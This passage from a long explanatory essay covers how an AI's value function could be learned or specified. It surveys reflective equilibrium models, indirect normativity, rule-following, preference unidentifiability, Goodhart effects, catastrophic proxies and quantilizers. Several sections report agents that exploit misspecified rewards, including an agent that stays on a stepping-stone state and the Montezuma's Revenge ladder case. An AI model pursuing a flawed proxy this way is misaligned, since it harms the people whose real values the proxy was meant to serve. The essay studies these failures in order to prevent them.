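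The earlier figures all came from a single network of implications. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely, using 576,000 set-ups with lists of six to nine sentences, 200 networks of implications, 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model (*Introduction*). Full equilibria were much rarer in these tests, making up 11.5% of the best-scoring states under the original formulas and 27.5% when the researchers replaced 1 − x² with 1 − x (*Full RE States*).

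The results on contradictions are mixed too. In the chapter *Consistency*, about half of the best states reached from contradictory starting commitments were free of contradictions. Consistent starting commitments led to contradictory ones about 5% of the time. With the 1 − x formulas, the best state never contained a contradiction when account had more weight than faithfulness, and always kept an initial contradiction when account had less.

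The search is hard to run on larger problems. Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* mentions a reconstruction of one well-known article on trolley cases that needs 25 sentences, so the computer would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. A version that changes one sentence at a time avoids this, but it misses the best state more often as the number of sentences grows. The researchers found no version that was best overall.

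People who start with different judgements may also end with different ones. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled agents who are each sure to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* models agents who can take account of precedents set by others. More connections between agents encouraged agreement but did not guarantee it. Agreement reached this way is also weaker evidence that a view is right than agreement among people who reasoned separately.

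### Defining the target as the result of reflection

If reflection improves people's judgements, a designer could make the judgements they would reach after reflection the target, without knowing what those will be. This approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

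Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In one of his examples, a person who wants a diamond chooses box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood what they wanted would give them box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and stopping it should require less agreement than making it act. The proposal sets out this aim without giving a method for calculating the wishes.

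Paul Christiano tried to write down a goal of this kind in mathematical terms. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record a large amount of data on how one person responds to what they see and hear.
2. They define a model of that person by looking at all the programs that would reproduce the data and giving the most weight to the simplest. The model also covers situations that nobody recorded.
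3. They define an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has a practically unlimited computer and plenty of time. The person can test ideas, run simulations and set up a better way to deliberate.
4. The person eventually writes down a utility function U, which scores possible outcomes.
5. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Steps 3 and 4 define U without anyone having to run them, just as "the trillionth prime number" defines a number without anyone having to calculate it. The AI can form reasonable beliefs about U before it can calculate U. For instance, it could be confident that U gives a very bad score to killing everyone long before it knew how U ranks two kidney patients.

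Christiano's (2012) proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* is one answer to the problem that a perfect model of a person copies their mistakes. He leaves it to the modelled person to find and correct them, so the designers don't need a theory of which answers are errors. The designers must still assume that this person, in the environment the proposal gives them, would correct more errors than they introduced. Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claims only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

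Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, in 2022. It starts from a real event in which a person receives a computer file containing a question and, perhaps a day later, saves another file containing an answer. The AI has to locate both files within its mathematical hypotheses about the world, then work out what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. This turns the person's day into a function from questions to answers. One answer can become the next question, so the AI can define a chain of thousands of such days, with the last answer stating what it should pursue. Researchers don't need a separate model of a brain, but they need a formal way to pick out the two files from a description of the whole universe. A mistake in doing so could produce "answers" that no person would have written.

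An AI system could also do the reflecting itself, starting with evaluations from its designers and changing them when its reasoning turned up a conflict or a better principle. The program by Beisbart and colleagues does this on a tiny scale. Such a system could improve on the views of its time. For example, a system fitted to the judgements of a slave-owning society might come to reject slavery. But a system that revises its evaluations might also reject something its designers were right about. In *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit*, an online exchange, one participant would expect reasonable results from humans who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but would not trust a series of language models to deliberate for as long and decide how to train their successors.

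### Objections and replies

Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it credible, so reflective equilibrium may only make a fiction coherent. This can happen in the formal model, where someone whose starting judgements all follow from a single principle can adopt that principle and reach a perfect score without giving up any of those judgements. A slaveholder whose judgements all follow from the principle that only free people's interests count can reach a perfect score in the same way.

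Defenders reply that the objection applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, the slaveholder must also consider rival principles, arguments against their own principles, and psychological findings about self-serving belief. Defenders compare a slaveholder who starts with an unshakeable commitment and still ends up with a terrible view to a creationist who follows scientific procedures without letting the evidence change their mind. This is a fair defence of the method when people use it, but when a program does, someone has to decide which arguments and background theories to include. Beisbart and colleagues suggest building background theories into the record of which sentences imply which, but this gives whoever draws up that record a great deal of influence over the result.

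Critics such as Peter Singer have called the wide version close to vacuous, since it can treat any objection as one more thing to consider. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this charge but points out that the method still excludes some approaches, such as declaring one class of judgements justified in advance. That may be enough for a philosophical method, but a search needs more definite instructions.

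Philosophers are less troubled by multiple endpoints than one might expect. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should trace where they diverged and ask whether either would now choose differently. If neither would, both views may be equally justified. A hospital could accept this and still have to decide which of two patients gets its only kidney. Coherent extrapolated volition acts only where people's wishes cohere, which works best when doing nothing is acceptable, but if the hospital does nothing, neither patient gets the kidney.

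No one can fully check the result of an idealised process. Held-out judgements are a poor test because the function is supposed to depart from people's present judgements wherever reflection would change them, so a departure could be an improvement or a mistake. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* notes that reflective equilibrium, like several designs for AI, uses self-referential criteria for convergence. A process that stops once its conclusions meet its own standards will do so even if an early error has corrupted those standards. Reflection can also stall at the start. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter worries that status games lead many people to want to freeze their moral views. A process that followed that wish would return roughly the views they already have.

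People can observe parts of a process even if they cannot run all of it. For example, they could give volunteers a week to reconsider their judgements about kidney allocation and check whether an AI had predicted the changes. But accurate predictions over a week would be weak evidence that the AI could predict changes over a thousand years.

Setting the weights in the formal model is also difficult. Beisbart and colleagues consider three options: the method itself might require particular values, the values might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. They also suggest looking for the weights that give the most plausible results. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe how philosophers already reason. But when the aim is to find out which moral judgements to keep, someone has to judge which results are plausible, and a person who is sure that whoever has waited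 longest should come first will favour different weights from someone who doubts it. Christiano's construction has no such weights, but its result also depends on choices such as whose brain to model and what to put in the room. The modelled person could revise some of these choices later, but someone else has to choose that person first.

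## Why agreement on the cases does not settle the function

Suppose a survey describes each kidney patient by two features: how many decades of life they would gain (0, 1 or 2) and how many dependants they have (0, 1 or 2). Rule A gives the kidney to the patient with more dependants and uses decades gained to break ties. Rule B adds the decades to 1.5 times the dependants and picks the patient with the higher score. There are nine possible patients, so a question can show any of 81 ordered pairs. The two rules give the same answer for 77 of them.

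The remaining four are two comparisons, each with the patients in both orders. The first compares a patient who would gain two decades and has no dependants with a patient who would gain nothing and has one dependant. Rule A picks the patient with the dependant, while Rule B picks the other patient by 2 points to 1.5. In the second comparison, each patient has one more dependant, and the rules disagree in the same way.

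If a volunteer follows Rule A and answers ten random questions, the chance that none of them is about these four pairs is (77/81)¹⁰, or about 60%. With sixty random questions, the chance is still about one in twenty. A held-out test might not reveal the difference either. If the search returned Rule B, that rule would match about 95% of the volunteer's answers to new questions, which is better than the best models achieved with real people. One question about the right pair would distinguish the rules, but a researcher has to think of both rules first to know which pair to ask about.

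Even all 81 answers would not determine the rule. Rule C adds the decades a patient would gain to 3 times the patient's number of dependants, and it agrees with Rule A on every pair in the survey. But between a child who would gain four decades and has no dependants and a patient who would gain nothing and has one dependant, Rule C picks the child by 4 points to 3, and Rule A does not.

### Sixty questions out of 6,561

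Study One by Boerstler and colleagues used four features with three levels each, which makes 81 possible patients and 6,561 possible comparisons. A session of 60 questions covers less than 1% of them. The simulated participant always put dependants first, then lighter drinking, then fewer past crimes, then years gained. Even so, random forests fitted to different sessions disagreed on about 770 of the comparisons on average, and logistic regressions on about 640.

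The candidate functions included a logistic regression that matches the rule exactly. If the levels of each feature are numbered 0, 1 and 2, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce the ranked list, because one step on any feature outweighs the largest possible deficit on all the features below it. Sixty answers were too few to single out the right function. More sessions would bring the result closer to the rule, as long as future patients resemble those in the survey.

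### Kripke on following a rule

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke used an example like Rules A and C to ask whether there is any fact about which rule a person is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his example, in which someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits their past usage is 5. Every sum they have done is consistent with both functions.

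The sceptic claims that there is no fact about which function the person meant, even if the person has a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour. Pointing to an instruction in the person's head doesn't help, because someone could read the instruction in a quus-like way too. Wittgenstein's version of the paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes, is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be made to fit the rule.

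Kripke rejects the reply that people must mean addition by "plus" because addition is simpler than quaddition. He argues that they know what they mean without working out which hypothesis best explains their past sums. That objection has less force against a search program, which has only past answers to work from. David Lewis argued that some functions are more natural than others, and that quaddition is a less eligible meaning because it joins two procedures with an "or". Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if there is one, it would exclude only oddities such as "Rule A for the first thousand patients and Rule B after that". It would not help the program choose between Rule A and Rule B, since both are natural ways to choose a patient.

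Other philosophers say that a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. But nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long for a human brain to process. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it could never get there. Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. This difficulty does not arise for the small kidney survey, because a volunteer can have a disposition for each of the 81 pairs.

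Errors are a harder problem for the view that people's dispositions determine what they mean. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On this view, 28 is correct for the function they have in mind, so they have made no mistake. Jared Warren proposes to count only the answers that people give when they are clear-headed. Critics respond that nobody can define the right conditions without assuming that the person means addition.

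Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up on finding a fact that determines which rule a person is following. He proposes instead that we may say someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough. Opponents argue that this is incoherent, because the practice of saying what someone means is itself governed by rules. Kripke's solution would also give little guidance on a pair of patients that splits the community 53 to 47. McDowell thinks the paradox depends on the false assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. If he is right, the volunteer may know which rule they are following, but the researcher still has to infer it from the answers.

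### Separating what people want from how they err

Answers to a moral survey can contain mistakes, just as a person adding numbers can forget to carry. When a volunteer passes over an obese patient, the answer may reflect a value the volunteer holds or a prejudice the volunteer would disown. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do, has to separate the two.

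Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and slips. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

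p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows π completely. They then show that any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return π. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones. Some of those are harmless, such as doubling every reward, and researchers can resolve some others by watching a rational person in enough different environments. But if they don't know how the person errs, even a record of the person's behaviour in every environment leaves the reward open.

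A volunteer might always give the kidney to the patient with more dependants. The explanation in each row of the table fits all of their choices.

| Reward | Planner | The volunteer, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the policy whatever the reward | Wants nothing and acts as they do anyway |
| 1 for whatever the volunteer does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Is fully rational and wants exactly what they do |
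| −1 for whatever the volunteer does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always does what they least want |
| The volunteer's real values, reversed | The volunteer's real planner, reversed | Hopes to harm the people they help, and fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Which row is true makes no difference to predicting the volunteer's next answer, but it matters to anyone who wants a machine to serve the volunteer's values. A machine that maximised the reward in the second row would copy every mistake, and one that maximised the reward in the fourth row would work against the volunteer.

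### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and one might hope that this would exclude such strange accounts. To make the idea precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

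1. Applying p to R gives π. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for π with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program for π becomes a program for each degenerate pair with another short addition. For instance, "reward 1 if this is the action that π picks" takes about a line of code. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
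3. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Two minus signs turn the true account of a person into its opposite, so the two are about equally complex.

All of this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters, so that the simplest pair is the right one. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the highest reward take little code. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, a designer who picked a language because it gave human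 values a short description would already need to know those values.

A small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a theory that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the argument doesn't determine whether the true pair or its reverse is shorter. That may depend on how the language happens to handle minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but their case for this is weaker. They point out that the true pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such differences. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the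 shortest way to generate it might be to simulate someone who has values and biases. One can also construct degenerate theories of physics, such as a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and physicists still find simplicity useful. The reversed pair is a more serious problem because it does not depend on the conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the account in which the volunteer wants nothing, because that account runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the same account, since its reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the second and third rows, whose planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't solve the problem either, because a mixture that uses the first row in some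 situations and the second in the rest could meet that requirement.

### Normative assumptions and how they can be wrong

Settling the function also requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people value or how they err that cannot be learned from observation alone. People evidently have some, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few minimal assumptions, the rest could be learned from data. There are several candidates for these assumptions, but each can fail.

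Economists often assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. This is a fair approximation for many purchases, but taken literally it implies that anyone who misses a goal they could have reached wanted to miss it.

Noisy rationality is a weaker assumption, standard in inverse reinforcement learning, that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so choose better options more often. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, so many of the functions fitted to kidney choices already rest on a normative assumption. Noisy rationality excludes the reversed account because it treats whatever people choose more often as what they value more. The assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If most volunteers share a prejudice against obese patients, the model records the prejudice as a value.

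Researchers can instead name particular biases, such as planning too few steps ahead, and estimate them together with the preferences. This corrects only the biases they thought to include. A more general approach is to treat people as making the best use of limited time and computation, so that apparent errors are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out and requires assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

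People can be unreliable judges of which of their answers were mistakes, although asking them seems more direct. Judgements about rationality vary between cultures, people have blind spots about their own biases, and the order of the questions can change how they describe their values. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one.

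It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. These wants are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But a human brain has no labels, and even in a labelled program we would have to be sure that the part called "estimate from the cards" did that.

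### People who are still learning

Some newer work adopts a normative assumption and examines how much can then be inferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees which films the person chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

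In one model, an observer watches a person make repeated choices, and the only assumption is that the person's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can identify the best option well by guessing whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how good the options are, because in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. For example, if someone ends up watching only thrillers, their choices give no further clue about whether they like comedies nearly as much or hardly at all.

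In the other model, the person becomes noisily rational as their estimates improve. They keep making some inferior choices, which reveals more about their values. Suppose the person values thrillers at 2, comedies at 1 and westerns at 0. With a standard amount of noise, they will eventually choose these genres about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and an observer can work out the gaps in value from the ratios between these percentages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of a method based on these frequencies keeps shrinking. The method requires knowing how noisy the person is and what the values add up to. It is still unknown whether similar guarantees hold for two weaker measures of success, which require only that the learned values lead to good choices or to a similar pattern of choices.

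Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to these results. Both models assume, before any observations, that people drift towards what is good for them. This assumption excludes the volunteer who always does what they least want.

### Means mistaken for ends

Even a perfectly rational choice can be ambiguous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

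The same doubt arises about waiting time in the kidney surveys. Some volunteers may favour the patient who has waited longer because they think queues are fair, and others because they take a long wait as a sign that the patient will soon die without a transplant. Both groups would give waiting time a positive weight, but if doctors could measure urgency directly, only those who care about the queue would want to keep it.

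Marklund and colleagues show how such a confusion can arise and how harmful the results can be. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short sequences of events they prefer. This method assumes that people add up the rewards within each sequence, but they also consider where a sequence leads. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and single-step comparisons that link all the possible states, the learned reward for a state equals the total reward expected from that state onward, apart from a constant. A state that is useful only for reaching other states is then treated as good in itself.

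Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. On each cycle, an agent that keeps heading for the goal spends about 100 steps waiting, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 999 in 102 steps, or 9.8 per step. If a faulty reward function assigns 50 to the stepping stone, the same cycle appears to earn 10.3 per step, but staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 50. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

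An agent with a learned reward did something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A one-time choice between two patients offers no such state to stay in, but managing patients' care over several years might.

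### Predicting choices in a new setting

Even if we know what an agent wants and that it always picks what it believes is best, its behaviour in one setting may not show what it would do in another, because we cannot observe its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for AI systems whose beliefs about the effects of their actions are accurate in the setting where they were observed.

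In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure affects how well each one works. Of every 100 patients, 40 naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all 40, and treatment 0 helps 20 of them. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would help anywhere from 40 to 100 patients and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80. Either treatment could therefore look better to the AI, and we can't tell which from its past choices.

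Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can exclude a choice. If 90 patients had the right blood pressure naturally, and treatment 1 helped all of them while treatment 0 helped 20, the ranges would be 90 to 100 for treatment 1 and 20 to 30 for treatment 0, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, observers cannot exclude any choice. They also cannot tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, if a fair decision is one that would have had the same expected benefit had the patient belonged to another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that the expected benefits are equal.

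Observers can narrow the range by watching the system in several settings, or by learning which hidden causes affect both blood pressure and recovery. The range widens again if the system has learned a proxy for the patient's health instead of health itself. Unless observers know how closely the proxy tracks health, they cannot use the system's record in the old setting to rule out either treatment in the new one.

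## What a small mismatch costs and how to limit it

Because many functions fit the same answers, a search will probably return one that differs from the target on some cases. The harm from those errors depends on how people use the function.

When a program searches for the plan that a function scores highest, a longer search is more likely to select a bad plan that the function overrates. Suppose a function scores plans for allocating kidneys. It scores 999 plans in every thousand correctly, but scores the other, a bad plan, above every good one. If a hospital uses the function to judge plans as staff propose them, it misjudges about one plan in a thousand. If a program instead generates n plans at random and adopts the one with the highest score, it adopts a bad plan whenever the n plans include an overrated one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for a hundred plans,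 63% for a thousand and over 99.99% for ten thousand.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Neth 2026, *Against Proxy Optimization*). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) illustrates it with the story of a governor of Delhi whose bounty for dead cobras led people to breed them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a variant called extremal Goodhart, in which aggressive optimisation leads to situations where the proxy is no longer useful. For example, weights fitted to patients with up to two dependants would still add points for a twentieth dependant.

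Good test results offer limited protection. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that if a learned reward's average error on test cases is low enough, optimising it does little harm. But no fixed error rate is low enough in every setting, mainly because optimisation changes which cases come up.

### When one wrong rating is enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the worst case. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f. The agent then changes the world to maximize g.

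An optimiser, in their definition, takes the function g, a starting probability for each state of the world and an amount of power k, and returns new probabilities. It must meet these conditions:

- With no power, the probabilities stay the same.
- More power never lowers the expected value of g.
- As power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum.

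They also require the expected value of g to approach its maximum, which follows from the last condition when values have upper and lower limits. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The function g is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, unlimited power brings the expected true value down to η or below. It is catastrophic without qualification if the expected value falls to the value of the worst state.

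The simplest result concerns a finite number of states with ratings from 0 to 1. The test allows g to differ from f on at most a share β of the states. If f's ratings are not all equal and none is 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, g cannot differ from f anywhere. Otherwise, g can match f everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1, so every optimiser of g ends up there.

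In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about one state in four, so it passes if β is 1/4 or more. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four settings equally likely has an initial expected true value of 0.50. At k = 1, the expected true value is 0.49 and the chance of a crash is 31%. These become 0.26 and 70% at k = 10, and 0.006 and 99% at k = 50.

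If human dispatchers proposed the settings and used the function only to compare them, they would presumably never propose turning both trains, so the same proxy would give the right answer every time.

A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so β would have to be below one in a million to exclude every catastrophic proxy. The threshold is higher if people rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to underrate all of those states as well as overrate a bad one, because otherwise an optimiser could pick a perfect state. If f gives at least three different ratings, the threshold is the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, the threshold is 5.1% instead of 0.1%.

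### Narrow spikes and wrong trade-offs

States of the world can also vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. For this setting, Cross and colleagues use a test that allows small differences between the proxy and f anywhere, and larger ones with a probability below β. They prove that some catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small the permitted differences and β are. They construct it by adding a spike to f at its worst point, so narrow that the test would almost never sample it.

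Another of their results covers agents whose functions include everything people care about but trade it off differently. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and whose function rewards both customer satisfaction, s, and meals served, m. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget requires s² + m² to be at most 100, and that the owner values 2s + m. The best plan is worth 22.4 to the owner. If the agent's function reverses the weights, to s + 2m, it chooses a plan worth 17.9. Some other function that rewards both leads it to choose ten units of meals and no satisfaction, a plan worth only 10.

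A plan is efficient if increasing anything people care about would decrease something else they care about. When the possible plans have limits, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some efficient plan has a true value of η or less. In the restaurant, every efficient plan is worth at least 10, so none of these proxies can bring the value down to zero. A complete catastrophe requires a plan that is both efficient and the worst possible, and such a plan exists only when the set of possible plans has an unusual shape.

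### Whether a search would find such a proxy

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these theorems show that catastrophic proxies can pass a test, but don't show that a search is likely to return one. Suppose a search gets one of the four railway settings wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random rating between 0 and 1. The result leads to a crash only if the wrong setting is the crash and its rating is above 0.9. The chance of this is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

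Random errors become more dangerous as the number of options grows, but they usually don't lead to the worst option. If ten of 1,000 options are rated at random and the best true value is 0.9, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten random ratings beats every correct one. The highest-rated option is then an arbitrary one, which is disastrous if most options are terrible, as they might be for a large railway junction, and fairly harmless if most are acceptable.

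In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the worst possible outcome is the wrong standard for judging catastrophe, since it is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about. They instead compare the value of an agent's results with baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and orthogonal value, which is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further the results fall from baseline towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic they are. By this standard, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but does not cause a catastrophe.

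Real errors are not random either. A smooth function fitted to survey answers is unlikely to have a spike at exactly the worst point, though it can be badly wrong about cases unlike any in the survey. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely a search is to return each function. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but note that the answer then depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann.

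The theorems also assume unlimited power. With k at 1, the railway proxy barely lowered the expected value. A hospital choosing among a dozen plans is much closer to that case than to unlimited power, but a program searching billions of plans may not be.

### What happens to features the function leaves out

One common error is to leave out some of the attributes people value, and this leads to bad results whichever attributes are omitted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that people want more of every attribute but that resources are limited. They prove that if optimising such a function settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources for something the function rewards.

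Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the system's function includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), for a total of 18.8. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement can first raise the total to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5). If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), for a total of 14.1.

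Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss has no limit. One requirement is compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or arbitrarily bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak to guarantee a loss by itself, because the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute may not be very low. In Neth's example, people value happiness plus beauty, and a system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This outcome is worse than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes any value function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too.

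Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The content example meets this condition, because the best total without any community well-being is 17.3, below the starting total of 18.8. Neth also points out that a proxy can be wrong in other ways. It might weigh the right attributes incorrectly, or track something that merely tends to accompany what people value.

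Every kidney survey omits some features. A function used only to rank two existing patients cannot drive the omitted features to their minimum. But a program that used the function to design a hospital's whole policy might cut pain relief to pay for more years of life, because the survey didn't cover pain relief.

### Choosing at random among good options

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a way to benefit from a proxy without fully optimising it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would normally take and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top share q. The expected hidden harm is then at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution, so choosing from the top 10% multiplies it by at most ten.

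How well a quantilizer works depends heavily on its base distribution. Suppose a quantilizer at the railway junction treats all four settings as equally likely and chooses from the top half. It picks either the crash or the best setting, for an expected value of 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random. If the base distribution instead comes from dispatchers who let both trains go straight most of the time and turn both by mistake once in 10,000 decisions, choosing from the top 10% causes a crash once in 1,000 decisions. A full optimiser would cause one every time.

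That is still ten times the dispatchers' own rate. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one crash is 63% with the quantilizer and 10% with the dispatchers alone. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also give up the best options along with the overrated ones, and unusual but excellent plans may hardly appear in the base distribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how to set the cutoff when at most a known share, q, of states is wrongly rated. The best guarantee comes from choosing at random among states rated at least 1 − √q. Suppose q is 1% and the ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cutoff is then 0.9, so a tenth of the states pass, and at most a tenth of those are wrongly rated. Even if the wrongly rated ones are worth nothing, the expected true value is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

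### Abstaining when candidates disagree

A search can keep every candidate function that fits the answers, instead of returning just one, and give a verdict only when all the candidates agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study such methods in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. These methods trade coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict, for accuracy.

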